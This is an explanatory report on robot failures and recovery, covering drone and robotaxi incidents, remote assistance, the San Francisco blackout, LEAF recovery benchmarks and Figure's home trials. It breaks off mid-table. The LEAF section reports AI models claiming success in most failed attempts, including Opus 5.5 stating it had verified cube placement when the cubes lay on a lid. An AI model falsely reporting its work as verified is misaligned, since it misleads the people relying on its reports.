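Most users of a robot have far less practice than the Brisbane operators, so they have to guess what it can do from how it behaves, and can easily guess wrong. In an experiment by Cha and colleagues that Honig and Oron-Gilad review, people thought a robot more capable if it spoke conversationally than if it used only functional speech. After an error, though, the conversational robot seemed less capable than the other. Conversational speech had apparently raised expectations that the robot's other abilities could not meet. In another study, by Lee and colleagues, warning people about a robot's limits beforehand helped.

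Users also misread a robot's behavior. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026), a study of robot failures in a turn-taking game, notes that people often have to infer the cause of a failure from what they see the robot do. Short and colleagues had a robot cheat at rock-paper-scissors, either by announcing a gesture it had not made or by changing its gesture. People took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed gesture for deliberate cheating, although the researchers had planned both.

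Honig and Oron-Gilad found good evidence that errors lower people's ratings of a robot's trustworthiness, but people may still follow a robot that has made them. When Robinette and colleagues tested a guide robot in emergency evacuation scenarios, the vast majority of participants followed it even though it had behaved faultily. Salem and colleagues likewise found that people carried out a faulty home robot's unusual requests. Surveying these participants only about trust would not have shown that they still obeyed the robots.

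*Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Murphy, Manzini and Peres, 2024) reports 51 human errors in the logs of 34 drone missions flown after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. Only three missions had no errors, and four failed to deliver usable data. The pilots were experienced, but when mapping software flew the drone, they relied on an automatic system much as any user would.

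In three of the four failed missions, a software bug moved the camera after takeoff so it no longer pointed straight down. The drones flew the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless for mapping. The pilots could have seen the wrong angle on their live displays. Murphy and colleagues fear that the pilots trusted the software too much and assumed everything was working because the navigation was. Each of these three failures wasted a day of mapping over areas that emergency managers urgently wanted to see. In the fourth failed mission, the crew did not switch on recording and then missed the problem in the check after the flight.

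The evidence for too much trust is indirect, because nobody recorded what the pilots were looking at or thinking. For the same reason, Murphy and colleagues could not sort the errors into slips and mistakes. For example, nobody can tell from a log whether a person who gave a file the wrong name meant to type a different one.

Thirty-three of the 51 errors were procedural errors made after the flight, largely in naming and formatting data. Every squad had trained or deployed under the same procedures within the past year, and each mission came with written instructions, yet procedural errors became more common over the last two days. Growing fatigue could explain the increase, but the squads were also returning to their own agencies' habits, and the logs are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The total of 51 is a minimum because it excludes in-flight errors that did not affect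 the data.

### Bystanders who get in the way

Bystanders have no training, and they may not want the robot to succeed. At a Japanese shopping mall, children repeatedly blocked a robot's path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Researchers interviewed 23 of the children who had seriously abused the robot. Most said they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing. Making a robot more lifelike might therefore attract some abuse as well as sympathy, though interviews with 23 children at one mall are not enough evidence to be sure.

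Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, developed a way for a robot to get away from children who abuse it, but a robot that is avoiding children isn't doing its job. Adults cause trouble too. hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that traveled by asking strangers for rides, covered thousands of miles before it was vandalized, apparently by adults, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. Its earlier rides were poor evidence that the next stranger would treat it well.

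People sometimes interfere with robots without malice, like the office worker who blocked a CoBot's corridor just to get some quiet. Bystanders also rescue robots, as when people pushed the STRANDS robots free. Designers could prevent kicks by keeping everyone at a distance, but then bystanders couldn't help either.

A robot on a public road meets people who aren't thinking about it. In 2026 a Waymo car struck a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The student got out of a car in a line of waiting traffic and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The Waymo was traveling in the opposite direction at 17 miles per hour (about 25 feet per second) and braked, but still hit the student, who reported minor injuries, according to the National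 Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

Other bystanders try to control traffic, such as police officers who direct cars by hand, and some break traffic rules. When human drivers illegally pass a stopped school bus, the behavior of the surrounding traffic is a bad guide to what the robot should do.

### Is the designer to blame?

A drone crash near Nogales, Arizona, on April 25, 2006, shows how much the phrase "human error" can leave out. US Customs and Border Protection flew the drone, a Predator B, from a ground station with two similar consoles. A lever on the pilot's console controlled the engine's fuel valve. The same lever on the camera operator's console controlled the camera's iris, and its middle position locked the iris. But if the pilot transferred control of the aircraft to that console, the middle position closed the fuel valve.

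SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference, reports in *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* that a pilot in a "hurry" skipped the checklist step of matching the two consoles' levers before transferring control. The second console's lever was in the fuel cutoff position, so the transfer cut off the fuel and the engine stopped. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of a required flight instructor. It listed repeated console lockups and inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer as contributing factors.

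The case against the designers is that, although the pilot made the final error, they chose a design that let a single skipped step stop the engine. People in a hurry skip steps. Suppose that pilots skip the checklist in one transfer out of 100, and that the levers don't match half the time. Out of 1,000 transfers, about five will cut off the fuel. Replacing the pilot after each crash won't change that rate, but a console that blocks the transfer until the levers match will bring it close to zero.

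The same reasoning applies to the hurricane drones. Murphy and colleagues counted the three camera failures as human errors because the squads did not fly again with other available software, but the pilots would have had no failure to miss without the bug. Carlson and Murphy's taxonomy partly meets this objection because it includes design failures among human failures. But then we can't tell from a high share of "human" failures whether to retrain the operators or redesign the controls.

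The designer's best reply is that an open world contains people who never touch the controls. No console layout would have stopped the children in the mall or the student in Santa Monica. An interlock works because its designers know which two levers have to match, but they don't know what strangers will do.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading passengers. After other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that the weather was clear and the road dry.

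The remote worker's answer was wrong, but the published account doesn't show whether the worker misread the scene (a mistake) or chose the wrong reply (a slip). In either case, one wrong answer was enough to undo the car's correct initial response. Waymo could require stronger evidence before a car passes a possible school bus, such as a second worker's agreement. Cars would then wait longer whenever the first worker was right, and a stationary car can also be a hazard.

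I think the designer's reply is right about individual acts but weaker about kinds of act. Nobody could have predicted that this student would cross at that moment, but children do step out from between cars near schools, and drivers do pass stopped buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, so stopped buses in Austin were a known problem by January. Although a company can't control how people behave around its cars, it can choose how slowly the cars pass a line of vehicles outside a school and how many people must agree before a car passes a bus.

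## Recovery, safe stops and human rescue

The deep-sea robot Sentry usually completed its mission even on dives with a failure event. A failure event becomes a mission failure only if neither the robot nor a person corrects it in time. Correcting it takes four steps: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, choosing a response, and confirming that it worked.

Each step depends on the one before. A robot that drops a cup without noticing may go on to pour coffee onto the table. If it notices but misdiagnoses a wet handle as poor aim, it will probably drop the cup again. Even if each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time once the robot has reached it, the robot recovers from only about 66% of its failures (0.9⁴).

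### Noticing that something is wrong

A learned policy produces an action for any camera image, even one unlike anything in its training data, so a failing robot may keep going without reporting an error. Agia describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks separately for two kinds of failure, erratic movement and lack of progress.

To detect erratic movement, Sentinel uses the fact that many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap, so the monitor can add up how much they disagree:

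score = D(plan 1, plan 2) + D(plan 2, plan 3) + …

Here D is the difference between two successive plans over the period they both cover. The policy is partly random, so the monitor samples many versions of each plan and compares the two sets. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that about 95% of successful runs stay below. A robot whose plans keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon builds up a high score.

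A robot can make consistent plans and still put an object in the wrong place, so comparing its plans with each other would miss the error. Sentinel therefore also shows a video of the run to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text, and asks whether the task is progressing.

Agia tested the monitor on a real robot that pushed a chair, using ten failed and ten successful runs. The plan comparison caught eight of the failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Ten failures are too few to show that the monitor rarely misses one, but the false alarm may matter more in practice. If a robot fails at one task in 100 and its monitor raises an alarm in one successful run in ten, people will get about ten false alarms for every real one, and they may stop responding.

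### Can AI agents repair their own failures?

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four steps of recovery by giving general-purpose AI models control of a simulated robot arm through software tools. The models received camera images, chose where to move the gripper and decided when the task was finished.

Each of the 40 tasks contains a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one, a key turns only counterclockwise, so repeating the usual clockwise turn never opens the lock. Each task has three versions, 120 in total, and the researchers checked every version with two scripted controllers. The controller given information about the trap succeeded, which showed that the task was possible, and the one without it failed.

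The first five levels each have one kind of cause, and a sixth set of tasks chains several traps together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six models tested, had the following success rates on its first attempt:

| Level | Source of the trap | First-attempt success |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The gripper and camera are out of alignment | 89% |
| L2 | Something disturbs the objects, and the robot has to restore them | 70% |
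| L3 | The standard strategy cannot work, as with a card too thin to pick up from above | 92% |
| L4 | Shapes mislead, as with a transparent lid | 20% |
| L5 | Weight distribution, friction or softness is not visible | 33% |
| L6 | Several traps follow one another | 28% |

GPT-6 Astra completed 50.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. Of its 120 runs, eight had no errors. In 52, the model made an error and repaired it within the first attempt. Another 44 succeeded on the second or third attempt, and 16 never succeeded. By the definitions used for Sentry, 93% of the runs had a failure event, but in nearly half of those runs the model corrected the error within the first attempt, without outside help.

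Part of the improvement over three attempts comes from trying again. To measure that part, Xie and colleagues also gave each retry to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the earlier attempts. On the tasks that allowed this comparison, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 45% to 62% without memory and to 86% with it, so more than half of the gain depended on what the model had learned from its failures.

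Finding the cause of a failure was the hardest step for the best models. In about half the cases where GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 missed the cause, they attributed the failure to a clumsy movement and adjusted speed, force or distance. Giving them the hidden cause raised the recovery rate from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra and from 43% to 93% for Opus 5.5. With the cause supplied, these two models could usually carry out the repair, while weaker models often could not.

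The models were also bad at confirming their results, claiming success in 85% of failed attempts on two tasks where the failure was hard to see. In one task, Opus 5.5 had to put cubes into a box with a clear lid. The gripper repeatedly stopped too high, and the model concluded that it had reached the bottom of the box. It released the cubes onto the lid and reported that it had verified their position. Asking it to check every goal raised its success on such tasks only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause. Touching the lid with the gripper would help more than a second look, because the lid is transparent.

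Better instructions can still help. Xie and colleagues wrote a short set of rules requiring the model to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck completed steps and change something important after each failure. With these rules, GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%. Its first-attempt success rate rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

### What a retry assumes

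On most LEAF tasks, the simulator put every object back in its starting place before the next attempt. Xie and colleagues point out that a person would have to do this in a home, so they treat first-attempt success as their main measure. For a robot working alone, the first-attempt rate of 50.0% is more relevant than the 86.7%, which includes the equivalent of human rescue.

Some failures also can't be undone. Retrying works only if the first failure did no lasting harm, so a robot can try again after misplacing a plastic block but not after breaking a glass. Software agents face the same limit when they delete data that has no backup.

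Suppose a robot succeeds on half of its attempts, and one failure in five breaks something for good. With up to three attempts, its chance of success is

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.8)² × 0.5 = 78%

If failures did no damage, the success rate with three attempts would be 87.5%. But allowing three attempts instead of one also raises the chance that the robot breaks something, from 10% to about 16%. Whether the retries are worthwhile depends on what it might break, which the success rate doesn't measure.

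### How a safe stop injured a pedestrian

When a robot can't continue, its designers usually want it to make a safe stop, meaning it halts or moves to a state they believe is safe. Engineers of driverless cars call this state a "minimal risk condition", and a car commonly reaches it by pulling over.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and one of its front wheels ran over her. Cruise later published two reports that it had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

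| Time after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff in Arizona connect while the car is moving |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

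The car's software detected the collision but classified a frontal impact as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. The woman's trapped body then made a wheel spin, and the software stopped the car because of the abnormal motion, without detecting the person underneath. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

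Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman concludes that safety work has to cover designs that are inadequate for a situation as well as parts that break. He recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, since the company paid for them and wanted to regain public trust. That makes their admissions more credible, including Exponent's that an attentive human driver would have realized there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

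The car had a reason to pull over, since a stopped car blocks traffic and may cause another crash, and San Francisco had already criticized robotaxis for getting stuck in the road. But it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. This holds up other drivers for a few seconds if the collision was minor, and it could prevent a severe injury if someone is under the car.

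Remote staff would also have had to pass on what they knew. They apparently realized almost at once that the car had dragged someone, but Cruise's crisis team did not establish this until 3:45 the next morning. A bystander called the emergency services, and neither group appears to have done so.

### When a robot can't simply stop

Standing still is often a better fallback than pulling over. An automatic freeze helped Team WPI-CMU's humanoid avoid a fall at the DARPA Robotics Challenge. But freezing may be unsafe for a home robot that is carrying hot soup.

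*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a robot arm carrying water. The arm could stop in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. At a starting speed of one meter per second and with steady braking, the gentler stop would take about 44 centimeters instead of 37. The difference is usually minor, but it matters if a child is standing 40 centimeters away. To stop gently in time, the robot would have to start braking earlier, so its controller has to account for the load before the robot needs to stop.

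Tsai and colleagues aim for what they call open-world safety, which means that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in situations its designers did not foresee, even when it can't complete the task. For example, a robot that abandons a soup delivery still has to put the soup down somewhere stable. They divide the problem into whether the robot's current rules still express what it has to protect and whether it still has a way to obey them.

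Their example for the first question is a robot that has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around a glass pitcher. A rule against touching the pitcher would not stop the robot from pulling it off the table by the cord. They propose that the robot look from another angle if it can't see where the cord runs, and leave the lamp alone if it still can't tell. They would also keep safety requirements separate from task instructions, so that a guest's request for a drink can't cancel a homeowner's rule about a locked room. The robot would keep a restriction in memory until it had evidence that the restriction no longer applied. For example, a cloth used to wipe up paint would stay off limits until the robot checked that it was clean, even if somebody interrupted the washing.

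For the second question, they propose that the robot predict hazards early and that a fast, simple controller handle emergencies without waiting for a slower AI model.

Tsai and colleagues present this as a research agenda, and their household scenarios are hypothetical. Parts of it exist, such as filters that block unsafe movements, but the proposal depends on the robot identifying which facts matter. The LEAF results suggest that current models are weak at this. Opus 5.5 had evidence of the clear lid each time the gripper stopped too high, but explained it away. A robot with the same weakness could look at the cord from three angles and still pull the pitcher off the table. Treating unresolved facts as unknown would help only if the robot recognized them as unresolved.

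### The people behind autonomous robots

If a robot can't recover and can't safely stay where it is, somebody has to help it. In *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) studied the people who set up, oversee and repair robots during deployments. They reviewed 36 papers that mention such work and added cases from their own experience.

In 2019, Porfirio put two small humanoid robots at the front desk of a university building, where they answered questions about parking and directions for about a month. A rare bug sometimes froze the conversation while a robot's arms kept moving. Wranglers stayed nearby and reset the robot, usually quickly. One day the main wrangler went to a meeting and nobody else was available. The bug occurred sometime in the next several hours, and the wrangler came back to a frozen robot with overheating joints.

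The wrangler let the joints cool, restarted the robot and put it back to work without knowing the cause. This was reasonable because the team would lose only some data if the robot failed. Finding and fixing the bug took several more days of reading logs. On most other days, a visitor would have seen a robot that seemed to run by itself.

Preparing a robot can take far more work than operating it. For a fundraising event, two wranglers spent about ten hours preparing a robot that one of them controlled remotely for four and a half minutes on stage. Porfirio and colleagues found that only a few of the 36 papers described troubleshooting as part of a wrangler's job. They think it is more common than that, but researchers don't report it. If so, published accounts of robot deployments leave out many of the interventions that kept the robots working.

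Robotaxi companies have remote workers for a similar purpose. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't watch the cars continuously, and a car's software can reject their advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the workers are in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Only a U.S. team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

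We can use these figures to estimate the most help the cars could get, but not how often they need it. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide about 11,800 hours of work a week, while the cars drive about four million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, human drivers would need 160,000 hours to cover that distance. Even if the remote staff were never idle, they would supply only about 7% of the labor that drivers would. This supports Waymo's claim that remote staff are not secretly driving the cars. The estimate leaves out the workers who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

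### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the power cut, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog and delayed some responses.

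That account left out how many cars got stuck. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that when state officials asked in January, Waymo at first declined to answer, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

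SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars, since there were only 829 cars. Waymo says some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic, congestion or other drivers. The 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts a car as a success even if it blocks an intersection for half an hour before driving on. SFCTA reports that people retrieved cars at least 63 times and that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

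The cars handled the first few hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55. Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as calling the episode an "operational management failure" that did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Each car that waited for an answer was doing what its designers intended, but having so many wait at the same time caused the trouble.

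A rough calculation shows why a remote team can be large enough on ordinary days but far too small on a day like this. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help every hour. On average, 50 remote workers will be busy. If the requests are independent, the number needed at any moment varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 50), so a team of 70 would be enough more than 99% of the time.

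Suppose half of the 829 cars in the blackout area request help within the same minute. Seventy workers would need about six minutes to answer those 415 requests, even if no car in any other city needed help. Meanwhile, the waiting cars would block the cars behind them, which may then need help too. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford's law school. Freeing them in order is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

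A larger fleet can make the problem worse. With 30,000 cars and the same rate of requests, about 563 workers would give the same protection against random variation, so each worker could cover 53 cars, up from 43. Service would be no worse on normal days, and the company could reasonably see the change as a gain in efficiency. But a blackout that affected ten times as many cars would produce ten times as many requests, and the company would have only eight times as many workers to handle them.

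The power cut also affected Waymo's own buildings, so the company had started recalling cars to its depots at about 3 p.m. Rescue plans often assume that whatever stopped the robots won't affect the rescuers. The city's emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, and one response took almost an hour. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

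Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark an area as having a blackout so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert could cut much of the 55-minute delay between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Marking the area is probably more useful, because it prevents requests that would otherwise all arrive together. But cars then cross more dark intersections without a human check, so the safety of this change depends on how often those checks caught mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed. Neither change would help much in an earthquake that blocked streets and cut the mobile network, because cars might need help for many different reasons and have no way to request it.

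## Learned robot policies in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

Robots that deliver, search or drive mostly have to get somewhere without hitting anything. Robots that make beds or install nuts also have to handle objects, which takes more precision. Epoch AI points out that a robot can be off by 10 centimeters when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. Nobody can write rules by hand for every glass in every kitchen, so developers hope that policies trained on enough varied experience will work in unfamiliar places.

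### From camera images to movements

The vision-language-action model (VLA) is a common type of learned policy for handling objects. It is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they built one.

Suppose a robot is told to pick up a cup. The software shrinks the images from three cameras to 224 by 224 pixels each, and the first part of the network converts them into numbers that represent what is in the picture and where. This part includes a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text, so it can connect the word "cup" with the right patch of the image.

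The second part, called the action head, combines these numbers with the current state of the robot's body and produces a plan of 50 small movements. Twelve numbers specify each movement of the robot's arm, gripper and base. The training data ran at 20 frames a second, so a plan covers about 2.5 seconds. The action head starts with random numbers and corrects them in ten rounds, until they describe movements like those a human demonstrator would have made in that situation. The robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

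Engineers train this kind of action head by adding random noise to recorded movements and adjusting the network until it can remove the noise. The network learns to reproduce movements, but the training doesn't test whether a movement achieved its purpose. This helps explain why a robot may keep going when it is failing, unless the demonstrations included a similar failure.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, divides control between networks that run at different speeds. According to Figure's *Helix*, a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* reports that the next version added a third layer, which handles balance and contact forces 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this layer on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion.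 The layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

### Why varied data should help

A policy trained in only one kitchen can succeed by relying on details specific to that kitchen, such as the height of the counter. If the demonstrations come from 100 kitchens, the height of any one counter no longer predicts where the cup is, but the image of the cup still does, so training favors using the image. Developers hope that the cues a policy learns from enough varied kitchens will also work in a new one.

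In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence called generalization to unfamiliar settings the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. It trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. According to Epoch AI, the model performed nearly as well in new homes as a comparison model trained directly in the test environments, although the robot often didn't succeed on its first try.

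Collecting demonstrations is expensive if somebody has to bring a robot to every home. For *RDT2*, a robot model presented in 2026, researchers used a hand-held device to collect more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations. Figure records people instead. According to its *Project Go-Big*, the company began collecting data in buildings owned by Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 residential units. By September 2026, Figure's dataset of human behavior, called Index, was growing by about 35 minutes every second, or about 50,000 hours a day.

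### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

On September 17, 2026, Figure published the largest test so far of whether such data helps a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where robots running its Helix 2.5 model were doing tasks "without any new training."

Figure did train the model to do these tasks. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese report on the test, Figure first trained the model on Index and then adapted it to each of three chores with demonstrations from other places. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were all new to the robot. An AI model and human reviewers checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding appeared in the chore demonstrations.

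Figure ran 140 trials of each chore. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results:

| Chore | Rule for success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Pillows in position, duvet the right way round, pulled up and flat | 94 (67%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

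In total, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Under the strict scoring rules, a robot that put away 14 of 15 toys got no credit, and a trial also failed if it ran over the time limit or a person had to step in for safety.

Those rules may make the chores look more different than they are. If success with one object doesn't affect success with the next, a 40% chance of putting away all of about 14 toys implies a success rate of about 94% per toy. For the towels, 62% implies about 89% per towel. The robot was probably better with a single toy than with a single towel, but the toy chore gave it more chances to fail.

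Figure chose the homes, the objects and the starting positions, though it took precautions against biasing the results in its favor. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that every trial began from a different arrangement. But a rented home is presumably emptier and quieter than one with a family living in it, and 极客公园's reporter thought the 30 homes looked like well-lit show apartments. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in one of Figure's videos, staff scatter the objects and a person hands the robot the basket.

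The videos also show only some of the trials. Adcock posted about four hours of footage, but folding four towels took more than five minutes in the trial that 智东西 describes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would take more than seven hours.

If the trials were independent, the 95% range for the overall success rate would be about 52% to 61%. The true uncertainty is larger, because each home had 14 trials on average and one awkward bedroom can cause several failures. The robot succeeded at least once in every home.

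To isolate the effect of Index, Figure trained a second model with the same design and chore demonstrations but without Index's human-behavior data. This model succeeded in 9% of trials. No single test chore made up more than 1.90% of Index, so the gain can't come mainly from extra practice at one chore, such as folding towels. This is good evidence that training on other activities helped the model do the chores.

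### What the critics said

Two other robot developers criticized the result within days. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failures. Sunday had reported success in 778 of 785 attempts to fold a garment (99.1%).

极客公园 warns against comparing the two figures directly, because each of Sunday's trials involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. That difference explains little of the gap, since a robot that folds 99.1% of garments would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, still far above 62%. The rooms and objects also differed, which may well account for more of the gap.

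Nikolai Ensslen, who develops humanoid systems, went further and argued that the numbers prove that imitation learning does not generalize. He defines generalizing as working in a new place every time, which combines skill transfer with reliability. A robot that succeeds in two-thirds of unfamiliar bedrooms has transferred a skill, since it could hardly make that many beds by luck. But Zhao and Ensslen have a point about whether it is reliable enough to work unsupervised. If success at each of the three chores is independent, a household that asked for all three every day would get them all done about one day in six.

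Zhao and Ensslen both compete with Figure, as 极客公园 notes in Zhao's case. They base their criticism on Figure's own numbers, though, and Ensslen praised the company for publishing them.

### Warehouses and laundries

The warehouse robots whose reliability Epoch AI puts above 99% have an easier job in several ways. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items ranging from books to bags of candy, works in a zone without people and barely moves from its spot. When it can't handle an item, it calls for a person. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place.

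The warehouse figure therefore depends on human help that a household would have to provide itself. If Vulcan passes a difficult item to a worker, the warehouse keeps running, and nobody would call that a mission failure. In a home, the owner would have to finish making a bed that the robot left half made.

Laundry allows a closer comparison because robots have done it in both businesses and homes. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours without human intervention, and it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. In a later commercial deployment, the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

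Physical Intelligence's robots handled a wider range of clothes, succeeding with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. They also succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult manual challenges, including unlocking a door with a key. Epoch AI's survey doesn't suggest that Physical Intelligence's robots are worse than DYNA's. Jeans are harder to handle than flat, nearly identical napkins because they are heavy, stiff and vary from pair to pair.

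Epoch AI concludes that transferring learned skills to new objects and places is the main bottleneck between demonstrations and deployment. A factory can keep its environment stable, but people buy new pans and move their furniture, and they won't want to retrain a robot each time.

### Factory lines and a 24-hour shop trial

Car factories are also controlled settings, but humanoids there have not matched the success rates seen in warehouses. Xiaomi reported that its robot installed nuts with a 90.2% success rate over three hours. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. It described the work as a proof of concept. Both figures come from companies with an interest in the results.

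A 90.2% success rate means that about one installation in ten fails. At 96%, one attempt in 25 fails, so a robot that tries to pack 1,000 parts a day would leave about 40 for someone else to handle. Ranking the two robots against each other, or against Figure's, would also require the number of attempts and the exact rule for success. The tasks need different levels of precision, since a nut has to line up with its thread, while a part in a box can usually be a centimeter out of place.

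Xiaomi later moved to an eight-hour shift. A longer shift can reveal problems that a three-hour run may miss, such as heat, wear and small errors that build up, but it doesn't by itself show that the robot installs each nut more reliably.

AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, tested endurance in a setting closer to an open world. In a 24-hour trial in a shop in November 2026, six robots performed 1,730 tasks, and four finished the trial. The robots worked at most 144 robot-hours in total, so they averaged at least 12 tasks per robot-hour.

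If the other two robots stopped because of faults, and faults came at a constant rate, four survivors out of six would imply a mean time between failures of about 59 hours. With only six robots, though, the 95% range runs from about 20 to 230 hours. The lower end would be similar to the reliability of rescue robots two decades ago, and the upper end would be a great improvement.

A shopkeeper also cannot learn from the count of 1,730 tasks how many requests went wrong, how many of these failures staff had to sort out, or whether the two missing robots were left in an aisle.

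### Where whole tasks break down

A success rate measures how often a robot fails, but not where in the task. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues studied where robots fail in tasks that require both moving around and handling objects, mostly in simulated kitchens. An AI planner chose each step, such as fetching a bowl, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model carried it out.

The vision-language-action model (VLA) succeeded in 80% of single-skill tests, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 longer tasks. These tasks had between two and 15 steps. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the system would complete 41% of the tasks on average, so compounding errors explain only part of the drop. The rest probably comes from problems between steps, such as when a robot drives to a counter and stops where its arm can't reach the bowl.

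Wang and colleagues attributed each failed run to the earliest error that the robot never corrected. An AI model reviewed every run three times, and people checked its suggestions against the recordings. When three reviewers independently classified 30 of the runs, they all agreed on 26. Of the 81 failures, 17 came from planning, 21 from navigation or where the robot stood, and 43 from handling objects.

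They then added four fixes one after another, without changing the VLA, and recorded which failures each one turned into successes:

| Fix added | Success after the fix (19% before) | Planning failures recovered | Navigation and position failures recovered | Handling failures recovered |
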